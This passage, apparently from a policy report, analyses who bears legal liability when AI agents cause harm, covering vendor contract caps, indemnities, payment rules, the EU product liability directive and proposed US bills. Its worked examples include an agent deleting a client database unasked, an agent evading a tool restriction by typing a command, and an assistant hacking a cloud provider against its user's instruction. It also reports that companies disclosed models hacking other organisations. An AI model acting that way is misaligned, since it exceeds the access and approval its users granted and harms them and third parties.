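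The judges in Hamm and Munich held companies responsible because the companies controlled the AI. A company might respond by giving up some of that control. It could sell an agent without monitoring it, leave every setting to the customer, or publish the model's weights. It might also avoid learning how customers use its product, much as British banks avoided learning about cash machine fraud.

American franchise law shows that the concern is realistic. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), a teenage employee of a California franchise said that her supervisor had sexually harassed her. The state's supreme court ruled 4–3 that Domino's was not vicariously liable, because the franchise owner, rather than Domino's, controlled hiring, supervision and discipline. Yet Domino's set detailed standards for how its franchises made and sold pizza. A franchisor can therefore keep the control it needs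 to protect its brand while leaving decisions that protect workers to its franchises. Similarly, an AI system provider could closely manage its agent's speed and appearance but leave approval rules to each customer.

Early internet law created an even clearer incentive, because a company could reduce its risk by not moderating content at all. In 1991 a federal court found that CompuServe was not liable for defamatory material it had distributed without reviewing. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher, largely because it screened users' posts. Congress removed the incentive in 1996 with Section 230, which shields online services from much of this liability whether or not they moderate. The same solution for AI agents would leave many victims with nobody to sue.

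Courts can respond without going that far by asking what control a company could reasonably have kept. Germany's highest civil court took a similar approach to Google's autocomplete, in a decision the Munich judges discussed. Responsibility for failing to prevent a harm depends on whether the company could have prevented it and could reasonably be expected to do so. It can matter whether the company could influence someone else who was able to stop the harm. Under this test, a company would not reduce its liability by giving up control it could reasonably have kept.

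Negligence law also has a well-known precedent for this approach. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather forecast, and few tug owners supplied one. Learned Hand, the judge behind the Hand formula, still found the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. A court that followed him could hold a system provider liable for leaving out an approval step even if its competitors had done the same. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposes this kind of duty in Tesla's appeal.

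This reply works best when the missing control is familiar and easy to apply. A firm that let its agent delete data unasked could hardly complain that it had no control at the time, since it had issued the agent's credential and could have issued one with fewer permissions. A developer that gives up control by publishing its model's weights is harder to judge, because publication also lets others study the model and run it on private data. According to Slaughter and May, the UK statement's position is that a developer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer should have prevented the misuse. A court would therefore have to decide whether publishing the weights was unreasonable before holding the developer liable for giving up control.

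## How contracts move the loss between developers, deployers and users

A judgment against the firm decides only who pays the client first. Whether the firm can pass on any of the $2 million depends mostly on the terms it accepted, probably by ticking a box, when it signed up for the agent. Under the standard terms of several large AI vendors, the customer bears almost all of such a loss.

### What vendors promise and what they can owe

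Businesses and individuals accept different contracts. The main business contracts are Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (in force in November 2026), Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026), dated 1 June, and OpenAI's Services Agreement. This report describes the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement, but OpenAI has used a newer version since 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary of the newer version, lists the same liability cap and a similar indemnity. Individuals accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) or Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect on 8 October.

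| Contract | Promise about performance | Vendor's liability cap | Claims the vendor covers | Claims the customer covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, business | Works as documented | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property | Breaches of the agreement, the customer's content and its own applications |
| Anthropic, business | None | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property | The customer's inputs and data, and uses that break Anthropic's rules |
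| Salesforce, business | Works as documented | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property | Unlawful or forbidden uses, the customer's data and applications it adds |
| OpenAI, consumer | None | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None | Any use, but only if the customer is an organisation |
| Anthropic, consumer | None | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None | Any use, including an agent's actions |

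Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, whatever the agent had destroyed.

A promise that the product works as documented gives customers little protection against a deletion. Documentation describes features, and an agent that uses a valid credential to delete a database may be working as described. If Salesforce breaks this promise, the customer's only remedy is to end the contract and receive a refund of prepaid fees for the remaining term.

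The firm can't avoid these caps by suing for negligence instead of breach of contract, because Anthropic's and Salesforce's caps cover both kinds of claim. OpenAI's 2025 business agreement lifts the cap for gross negligence, a much more serious failure than ordinary carelessness. California law governs Anthropic's and Salesforce's business contracts with American customers. It generally lets businesses agree to cap liability for ordinary negligence, but it doesn't let a company escape liability for its own fraud or deliberate harm.

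The firm may not recover even the capped amount, because all five contracts exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. Anthropic's business terms also exclude lost data. The firm would have to argue that the $2 million was a direct loss before the size of the cap mattered.

### Indemnities for copyright but not for agent actions

All three business vendors will defend a customer accused of infringing intellectual property by using the service, but none promises to cover a claim that an agent deleted data, paid the wrong person or broke into a server. The best-known promises Microsoft and Google made to their generative AI customers in 2023 also concern intellectual property.

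Vendors have a reason to treat copyright risk and deletion risk differently. A model developer chooses its training data, and customers can't inspect it, so the developer is clearly the better party to bear the copyright risk. The harm from a deletion usually also depends on the credentials the customer gave the agent and the backups the customer kept.

A vendor can insure its customers against a risk it only partly controls. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, withdraw the copyright indemnity if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. A system provider could cover an agent's deletions on similar terms, provided the customer left the approval step on and kept backups. The provider would then gain from improving the approval step, and the customer would have a reason not to switch it off. The card networks' chip rule worked similarly.

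### Making the customer the supervisor

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI added a section on agents to its service terms, according to ConductAtlas (2026). The section applies to "dots and related agentic features". Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give these agents, and are responsible for what the agents do on their behalf. They must also oversee the agents in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, which includes setting limits and reviewing actions.

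Anthropic's consumer terms go about as far. They define "Actions" as things the service does for the user, such as manipulating software or interacting with other systems, and make the user responsible for all of them. The user also agrees not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy, which is difficult when the action has already taken effect, for example by deleting data. Anthropic's business customers must decide for themselves where human review is appropriate.

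Salesforce's *Einstein Platform Notices and License Information* (2026), published on 22 May, cover its Agentforce agents. They warn that generative AI can be unpredictable and harmful, and state that the customer "assumes all responsibility" for the generated content. Agentforce can run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the customer must also follow those developers' usage policies. Under the main agreement, a customer that breaks the rules in Salesforce's documentation has to cover the resulting claims. A customer that breaks a model developer's rule may therefore have to reimburse Salesforce, even if it has no contract with that developer. Under the August version of Salesforce's own AI policy (Salesforce, 2025), a violation of that policy is also a material breach of the main agreement.

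It is reasonable to make users responsible for the access they grant an agent, since nobody else can decide it for them. Making them responsible for reviewing the agent's actions is harder to defend. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so a vendor that relies on users' review knows that it often fails. A contractual duty to review won't make users read more carefully, but it does let the vendor argue that a user who didn't review carefully should bear the loss.

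### The $2 million loss under a $100,000 cap

Suppose the client sues the firm and wins the full $2 million. The firm paid the system provider $100,000 in the past year, and the provider uses a 12-month cap like those above. If the firm overcomes the disclaimers and exclusions, it recovers $100,000 and bears the other $1.9 million.

The provider can then try to recover its $100,000 from the model developer, but it will probably get nothing, because the developer made few promises about the model's behaviour and excluded liability for lost data. The developer's liability cap is unlikely to matter, since it depends on everything the provider paid for the model in a year, which could be millions of dollars for a popular product.

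In the earlier example, a $30,000 approval step cut the yearly chance of the deletion from 4% to 1%. A provider whose loss is capped at $100,000 would save only 3% of that, or $3,000 a year, so it won't build the step. The step would pay for itself only if the cap reached $1 million, which would require a customer spending $1 million a year on the agent.

The firm may also have capped its own liability. If its contract with the client limits that liability to the $200,000 the client pays each year for maintenance, most of the loss stays with the client.

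| Party | Bears if only the provider has a cap | Yearly saving from the gate | Bears if the firm also has a cap | Yearly saving from the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client | $0 | $0 | $1.8 million | $54,000 |
| Firm | $1.9 million | $57,000 | $100,000 | $3,000 |
| System provider | $100,000 | $3,000 | $100,000 | $3,000 |
| Model developer | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If only the provider's liability is capped, the gate saves the firm enough to be worth building. This is a fairly good result, because the firm has the widest choice of effective gates. If the firm's liability is capped too, only the client has reason to pay for the gate. The client would have to buy it from the firm, in the kind of bargain Coase described, or restrict the firm's access to the database.

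Neither arrangement is enough if several parties must each build a gate, because at most one of them bears enough of the loss to have a reason to build one.

A provider has more reason to build a gate when it can build it once for everyone. If it has 1,000 such customers, an approval step that costs $500,000 a year across the whole product costs $500 per customer, well below the $3,000 it saves. Liability caps are therefore most likely to discourage gates that a provider must adapt to each customer, or that slow the agent enough to lose sales. Providers also want to avoid the bad publicity of a deletion. Anthropic limits its liability in both of its contracts and still built an automatic check on dangerous commands, though that check also made its product more convenient.

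### Claims that travel back down the chain

The firm's claim moves up the chain and shrinks to the cap. A claim that starts at the top can move down without shrinking.

Suppose the client sues the model developer directly and wins. Under OpenAI's 2025 business agreement, a customer must cover third-party claims related to applications it builds with OpenAI's services, and the agreement's liability cap doesn't apply to this indemnity. A coding agent built on an OpenAI model is such an application. OpenAI could therefore ask the system provider for the whole $2 million, and the provider could pass the claim on to the firm if their contract has a similar clause.

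The outcome isn't certain, because courts often refuse to make one company pay for another's negligence unless the contract clearly requires it. Anthropic's business terms also withhold the indemnity to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own breach or violation of the law. Anthropic and OpenAI both exempt indemnities from their liability caps. Salesforce does not, so a customer's duty to reimburse Salesforce and Salesforce's duty to reimburse the customer both stop at 12 months' fees.

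The consumer contracts differ more sharply. The cloud provider that Alice's assistant hacked might sue the company that sold her the assistant. Under terms like Anthropic's, that company could then ask Alice to cover the claim, because she agreed to indemnify it for the agent's actions. Under OpenAI's terms she would owe no indemnity, because they require one only from businesses and organisations. Consumer law might protect her in either case.

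### Why a stranger isn't bound

A contract ordinarily binds only its parties, so the provider's cap doesn't limit claims by the client's customers. If the deletion harms them and they can prove negligence, the provider owes them their full loss. But as IMDA's working group notes, people outside a contract generally can't enforce its protections.

A contract can still benefit companies that are not parties to it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms also limit the liability of their suppliers. If a system provider copied that clause, it could cap the claim of a firm using the system against the model developer, even though the firm and the developer had never dealt with each other.

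Claims by people outside the contract can restore some of the incentive that a liability cap removes. Suppose the deletion also costs the client's customers $1 million, and the provider expects to pay for that loss. The approval step would then save the provider another $30,000 a year, bringing the total to $33,000, which is just enough to justify building it.

An indemnity from the firm could remove that incentive again by shifting the $1 million loss back to the firm. If the firm can't pay, however, the provider bears the loss, so a provider may have more reason to restrict agents sold to small, poorly funded customers than the same agents sold to a bank.

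### Who gets to negotiate

Large customers don't have to accept every standard term. In 2024, OpenAI had a separate enterprise agreement for US government buyers. Salesforce gives a signed order form priority over its main agreement, so a customer with enough leverage can negotiate a higher liability cap in the order form. Salesforce treats any terms that a customer adds to its own purchase order as void. Anthropic will change its business terms for a customer only in a document that both sides sign.

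A cap based on fees already favours large customers. A bank that spends $5 million a year on an agent could recover up to $5 million, while the firm would recover $100,000 for the same deletion. Spending is also a poor guide to how much an agent can destroy, because an agent that costs $200 a month can hold a credential to a database worth millions.

Data on what customers negotiate are scarce, partly because the contracts require secrecy. Salesforce, for example, treats the terms of its agreements and order forms, including prices, as confidential. In March 2025, Stanford University's CodeX centre published figures from TermScout, a company that sells contract reviews. In that data, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, 33% offered an intellectual property indemnity and 17% promised that the product would match its documentation. TermScout benefits if buyers think that contracts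 need careful comparison. Its figures also cover AI vendors in general, before most of them sold agents, and don't show how much of a contract a determined buyer could change.

Consumers have almost no power to negotiate contract terms. Some laws, including Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, already limit what liability a company can disclaim, and some new bills would void terms that shift liability for AI.

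Contracts also affect whether small claims are worth bringing. OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes with business customers to private arbitration, and OpenAI does the same with consumers. Both companies bar class actions in at least some of their contracts. If an agent made the same $80 mistake for thousands of people, each would need a separate claim. OpenAI's consumer terms allow claims in small claims court and group similar arbitrations into batches of up to 50 when the same lawyers bring at least 25. Even so, many people wouldn't bother, and the company would have less reason to prevent the mistake. Arbitration also produces fewer public rulings, so other companies have less guidance on what counts as reasonable care.

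### When an agent spends money

A purchase also involves the bank, card network and merchant that handle the payment. They need to know whether the user authorised it, which is harder to establish when an agent makes the purchase.

American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but a purchase is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. For debit cards and bank accounts, the rules generally don't protect a customer who gave someone else the means of access until the customer tells the bank that person is no longer authorised. Lawmakers wrote these rules with people who borrow or steal cards in mind, and how they apply to software is unsettled. If Alice gives her agent a card to book a flight and it books the wrong month, her bank could argue that she authorised the agent to buy and that its mistake is a matter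 between her and the airline.

Payment companies have tried to make a user's authorisation easier to prove. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced programmes that give an agent a digital token in place of the card number, so that banks can tell the agent's purchases from the cardholder's own. In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, which records the user's authorisation in digitally signed "mandates". Users sign for the exact basket if they are present at the purchase, or sign instructions beforehand, with conditions such as a maximum price, if they will be absent.

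A mandate is evidence of what the user allowed, and it can also limit spending if the payment system blocks purchases outside its terms. It doesn't settle who pays for a mistake. If Alice's mandate specified a flight in May, she can prove that the June booking broke it. If it specified only a price below $600, the airline can use it as evidence that she allowed the booking.

When a cardholder disputes an online purchase as fraudulent, the merchant usually bears the loss unless the bank had verified the cardholder. Merchants therefore have a reason to demand proof of authority or to refuse agents altogether. The company that supplies the agent has much less to lose. OpenAI makes users responsible for transactions the agent makes on their behalf, and requires them to give suitable purchase guidance, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. Its *Merchant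 Feed Terms of Service* cap OpenAI's total liability to a merchant at $1,000 and require the merchant to indemnify OpenAI. The loss from a disputed order therefore falls mainly on the user, the merchant and the bank, although the agent's design may have caused the dispute.

Businesses can negotiate better terms for themselves. IMDA describes a company whose agents buy goods continuously while staff review the purchases only once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week, so that staff could still undo mistakes they find in the review. A supplier would presumably charge for that right, and a small buyer might not be able to get it at all.

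### The case for leaving the loss with the customer

Vendors have a good argument for these terms. The deploying firm knows which database is live, which credential the agent holds and whether a backup exists. A vendor that bore the loss would have to charge every customer for the risk without knowing any of this.

Suppose the provider covered the whole $2 million and charged every firm the same amount for it. Half the firms have a gate and an expected loss of $20,000 a year, and the other half have no gate and an expected loss of $80,000. The provider would have to add about $50,000 to everyone's price. A firm with a gate would pay that plus $30,000 for the gate, so it would save money by removing it. If firms bear their own losses instead, a firm with a gate expects to pay $50,000 in all and a firm without one expects to pay $80,000, so firms have a financial reason to take care even when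 the provider can't see whether they do. Limiting the provider's liability also helps keep prices down, and Anthropic tells consumers that it wouldn't offer its services on the same terms without these limits.

The argument is strongest when the harm comes from a badly chosen credential, and weaker when it comes from a flaw in the product, such as a tool restriction that the agent can avoid by typing a command. The firm may not know about the flaw and can't repair it, but it still bears the same $1.9 million under the contract.

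Customers are also poorly placed to find such flaws. Salesforce forbids accessing its services to monitor their performance or functionality, or to benchmark them. The ban may be aimed at competitors, but it isn't limited to them. OpenAI gives business customers a report on its security audits once a year if they ask. The report helps them judge whether OpenAI protects their data, but it is much less useful for judging how often an agent goes beyond its task.

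The product can also change after the firm has assessed it. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to notify business customers of an update only if the update materially reduced what the service could do. Customers then had five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that made an agent more likely to act without asking wouldn't reduce its functionality, so it might not require notice.

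Some terms make gating easier. Anthropic can suspend a business customer if it reasonably believes there is a risk to its services or a breach of its rules, and it owes nothing for losses the suspension causes, including lost data. Without that protection, a developer might hesitate to stop an agent in the middle of a customer's work. The right is useful only if Anthropic notices the danger in time, and the terms don't oblige it to act.

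The claim that these contracts price the risk openly is the weakest part of the case. None of the five offers a higher liability cap for a higher fee, so a customer can't compare the price of more protection with the price of its own approval step. If a provider sold a $1.5 million cap, the approval step would save the provider $45,000 a year for each customer that bought the cap, so the provider would have reason to build the $30,000 step itself.

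## Product liability law and the new liability bills

Legislatures can override contracts that leave the customer with the loss. The European Union will do so for some losses from 9 December 2026, and members of the US Congress have proposed several laws. Most of these would make the companies that build AI systems pay more often. But the EU rules, and probably the most detailed US bill, would not compensate a business for lost business data, which is the loss in the running case.

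### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products, whether or not the manufacturers were careless. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December.

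An agent that went on sale in November stays under the 1985 rules, which left unclear whether software was a product. A later update can bring the agent under the new rules, because the EU treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

The new directive lists software as a product. Under its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, this applies whether the software runs on the user's machine or over a network, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. In the running case, the system provider would be the manufacturer of the agent, and the model developer would probably be the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, an injured person could claim the full loss from either. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the provider's design or instructions.

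A company that merely uses an agent is not liable under the directive. It counts as a manufacturer only if it built the agent or substantially modified it.

### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its design, its instructions, its foreseeable use and any ability to learn after sale. The recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. A system provider therefore couldn't use the unpredictability of AI agents as a defence.

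It also could not rely on the general disclaimers that worried IMDA's working group, because under the directive a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe.

The recitals also treat some misuse as foreseeable, including mistakes people make with machinery when they lose concentration. A court could reason the same way about someone who has already approved dozens of an agent's requests that morning and approves the next one without reading it. If so, an approval step that most people click through might not make a dangerous agent safe.

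A manufacturer also owes the victim full compensation when a third party's carelessness contributes to the harm alongside a product defect. A system provider therefore could not reduce someone else's claim by showing that an engineer had clicked "approve". If the victim clicked it, a court may reduce the compensation for the victim's own fault.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence for software that remains under their control, which includes any product they can still update. Suppose a system provider learns in March that its agent can get round a tool restriction, and still hasn't fixed the flaw when the agent destroys someone's family photographs in June. The provider can't defend itself by arguing that the agent was safe enough at launch.

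A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific knowledge available. The recitals apply this test to the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so a company that keeps control of its agent has to keep up with research on agents. This gives it a reason to improve its gates after release.

The directive is harder to apply to models that anyone can download. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds a commercial agent on such a model is liable for defects in the whole product.

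### How a victim can prove it

The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This could be very difficult with an AI agent, because the company holds the logs and test results. The directive helps in several ways:

- If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
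- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A product that lacks legally required logging would break such a rule.
- If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

A claimant suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works to show that proof is too difficult. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but the presumptions should still make claims cheaper and more likely to succeed, and so raise the share of the loss that a manufacturer expects to bear.

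### Why the directive misses the running case

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction of data that isn't used for work. The client is a company and its database holds business data, so the directive doesn't cover the $2 million loss.

Data is excluded even if it is only partly used for work. A freelancer whose AI agent ruins a laptop used for both work and leisure can claim for the laptop, but not for a digital address book that lists both friends and clients.

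The directive doesn't help the victims in Alice's case either. The cloud provider that her assistant hacked is a company, so it can't claim under the directive. The other customers suffered a data leak, which the recitals distinguish from destruction of data, and purely financial losses, which don't create liability under the directive by themselves. The client and the cloud provider would have to rely on contract and negligence claims, which the directive leaves in place.

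The directive covers an assistant that deletes someone's family photographs or turns off the heating in winter so that the pipes burst, but small claims may have little effect on the manufacturer. Suppose a home assistant used by 100,000 people destroys the personal files of 100 of them each year, at a cost of €500 each. The total loss is €50,000, so a €20,000 gate that prevented most of it would be worth building. If only five of the victims claim, the manufacturer pays €2,500 and saves money by leaving the gate out. Representatives can bring claims for many victims at once, which should help if consumer groups take on these cases.

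### Contracts and late national laws

Under the directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. Caps of $100 or a few months' fees, like those in the consumer terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, would have no effect on these claims.

Companies can still divide the loss among themselves after one of them compensates the victim. The directive leaves most of these repayment claims to national law, and it expressly lets a small software maker agree with a manufacturer that the manufacturer won't seek repayment. A large model developer's liability cap might therefore prevent a system provider from recovering what it paid a victim.

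The directive requires each member state to pass its own law by 9 December, and many states were behind schedule. In September, the Drug & Device Law Blog (2026) reported that Lithuania and Croatia had passed theirs over the summer and that 12 countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven more had taken only initial steps. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

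Delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a victim generally can't enforce it against a private company until a national law implements it. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but some victims may still have weaker rights than the directive provides.

The national laws will also differ. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found differences in the defence for undiscoverable defects, compensation for non-material harm, and how much evidence companies must disclose.

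### The AI LEAD Act

American courts have begun to apply product liability to AI without new legislation. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court accepted that a chatbot app could be a product and allowed a claim that the app had contributed to a minor's suicide to proceed.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would make this a federal rule. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, and it had not advanced by 3 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The bill draws partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*).

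The bill defines a developer to include the model developer and the system provider. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a foreseeable way.

To win a design claim based on carelessness, the victim would have to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as an approval step that competitors already offer, could have reduced the risk. The victim wouldn't need to show this if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill doesn't define.

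**Deployers.** A deployer would be liable like a developer only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. If the developer was in the lawsuit and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss any other deployer that requested it. This rule would protect a small business that bought a faulty agent and used it as intended. But it would also protect the firm in the running case, which had the widest choice of gates, because giving a coding agent an unnecessarily powerful credential is careless but probably isn't a substantial modification or intentional misuse.

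If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would owe whatever the developer would have owed. Deployers would then have a reason to buy from developers that could pay damages and that American courts could reach. They might also hesitate to use a model downloaded from a foreign laboratory.

**Contracts.** The bill would bar developers from using contracts with deployers to waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm it covers, and would make such terms unenforceable. It doesn't define what is unreasonable, but a $100,000 cap on a $2 million loss could plausibly qualify. If a court struck out that cap and the firm proved a claim for the full loss, the approval step would save the system provider $60,000 a year instead of $3,000, making it worth its $30,000 cost.

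The ban doesn't mention indemnities. A developer could argue that a clause making a customer cover other people's claims doesn't limit the developer's liability, since the developer still pays the victim first. A court might reject this argument because the indemnity has the same effect on who bears the loss as a limit on liability.

The bill lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general as able to sue, although its headings refer to harm to businesses. The client probably couldn't sue for its own $2 million. Its individual customers could, and unlike the EU directive, the bill covers financial losses. If they lost $1 million, as in the earlier example, the approval step would save the system provider an expected $30,000 a year, exactly what the step costs. State claims against the firm would remain unless a court found that they conflicted with the federal law.

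The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm had happened earlier. That would help existing victims, but it couldn't change how careful companies had been before the law passed.

Another proposal, the Trump America AI Act, would also give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. It was a discussion draft in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

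### Two proposals prompted by rogue agents

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the bill would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Supporters argued that the bill would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

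Descriptions of the liability standard in Hawley's plan differ. Stanciuc writes that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which resembles negligence. Roll Call describes the plan as covering reckless design and reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so it is harder to prove than negligence. A recklessness standard could also discourage developers from testing for dangers, because knowing about a risk could make them liable.

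Either version could cover the hack by Alice's assistant, though Alice herself was hardly reckless, since she had told it to ask before any high-impact action. Neither version seems aimed at the running case, where the agent uses a valid credential to delete a database. The bill has the advantage of covering both builders and users of agents, so it could give more than one party a reason to build a gate.

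Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act focuses on developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on 7 October that the proposal would make it easier for third parties to sue them. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also noted that the proposal was still draft legislation at that time.

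A strict rule like this spares victims the hardest part of a negligence claim. Its effect on developers' behaviour will depend partly on how the final bill treats contracts. If uncapped indemnities like the one in OpenAI's 2025 business agreement remained enforceable, a developer could pay the victim and then recover the money from a system provider.

### Model bills for the states

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two bills for state legislatures to adopt. They apply to "frontier" models, roughly the most powerful general-purpose ones.

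The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify these models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could avoid being treated as the manufacturer only by proving that someone else had altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) would not count as such an alteration.

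This bill has the most detailed treatment of gates. In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether people could have understood and overridden it in time to prevent the harm. Suitable controls would depend on how independently the model worked:

- approval of each action, for a model that works interactively under a person's direction
- live monitoring and the ability to intervene, for a model that works under supervision
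- limits set in advance, with monitoring and a way to stop the model, for one that works alone within those limits

The court would also ask whether people could realistically use these controls, and an impractical control would not rule out a defect. The bill addresses the problem in Anthropic's experiment, where most testers approved a dangerous command. A company would benefit from making its approval requests clear and less frequent, and from testing whether people read them. Developers would also have to keep safety records for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

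Under the bill, a court would judge the model, but approval screens are part of the system provider's product. The court would have to decide how much a model developer must do to ensure that its customers build good screens. It could fairly easily require the developer to give clear guidance, but inspecting every customer's product would be expensive.

If the model was defective, distributors and deployers that helped cause the harm would also be jointly and severally liable. Courts would divide the loss among them based on factors such as their causal role and access to information. Under this bill, the firm in the running case could therefore have to pay for its carelessness with the credential, but only if the model itself was defective. State law would still decide which losses the client could claim, and many states restrict product liability claims for purely financial loss.

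The bill would void contract terms that make others in the supply chain indemnify a frontier developer. It doesn't expressly void a promise by the firm to indemnify a system provider that isn't a frontier developer, so the provider could still shift some of the loss to the firm.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make frontier developers strictly liable for disasters, such as those that kill at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage within a year. It would exempt independent deployers and system providers from this liability, but not from other laws, and would void indemnities for developers. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable disasters for the next five years. Like any liability for downloadable models, this rule could affect only what the developer does before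 release.

The running case is far too small for this act to cover. American courts usually reserve this kind of strict liability for uncommon activities, but the act would bypass that limit by declaring frontier AI development abnormally dangerous.

### A shield when a professional decides

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI product to serve a client. To qualify, developers would have to meet conditions that include disclosing information about the product. According to Steptoe's tracker, this bill too had not moved past introduction by August 2026.

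The U.S. Senate's text leaves state claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation in place, and NBC News reported that the bill would give no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill would not cover self-driving vehicles.

The engineer in the running case probably would not count as a learned professional. But the bill's reasoning could easily extend to agents, because system providers already argue that the person who approved a step should be responsible for it.

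### How the proposals compare

| Law or proposal | Who pays | Standard | Can contracts undo it? | Gate it mainly rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU directive (in force from 9 December, subject to national laws) | Manufacturers of the agent and its components | Strict, if the product is defective | Not against the victim, but companies can still divide the loss | Safe defaults and updates |
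| AI LEAD Act (introduced 2025) | Developers, and deployers that modify or misuse the product or replace an absent developer | Negligence, plus strict liability for dangerous defects | Not through unreasonable limits; indemnities are unclear | Better product design |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (introduced 2026) | Developers and users | Recklessness or a lack of reasonable limits | No rule reported | Limits on hacking |
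| CLAIM Act (draft, October 2026) | Developers | Strict | No rule reported | Training, monitoring and limits on access |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act (model bill) | Developers, distributors and deployers | State product liability law, with added tests | Developers cannot demand indemnities | Controls that people can really use |
| ARCH Act (model bill) | Frontier developers | Strict, for catastrophes only | No | Testing and decisions about release |
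| RISE Act (introduced 2025) | Usually the professional or the client | Developer immune unless reckless or worse | The shield makes a contract less necessary | Review by a professional |

Most of these proposals give the developer or system provider a stronger incentive than today's contracts do. But the firm chooses the credential, and that choice was the easiest gate in the running case. Only the AI Agent Accountability Act and the Frontier AI Product Liability Act clearly aim to make careless deployers pay, and each sets conditions that the running case might not meet.

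### Is existing law enough?

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has rejected new safeguards but has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, his AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, without specifying what would happen if they didn't.

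The economic case for relying on liability is good. A regulator that requires a particular precaution may choose badly, because it knows less about agents than the companies that make them. A company that must pay for harm can choose whichever precaution works best for its product, and change it as the technology develops. Supporters of the AI LEAD Act argue similarly in a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, stressing that the bill doesn't prescribe particular safety steps. Many Republicans also fear that new rules would help China catch up.

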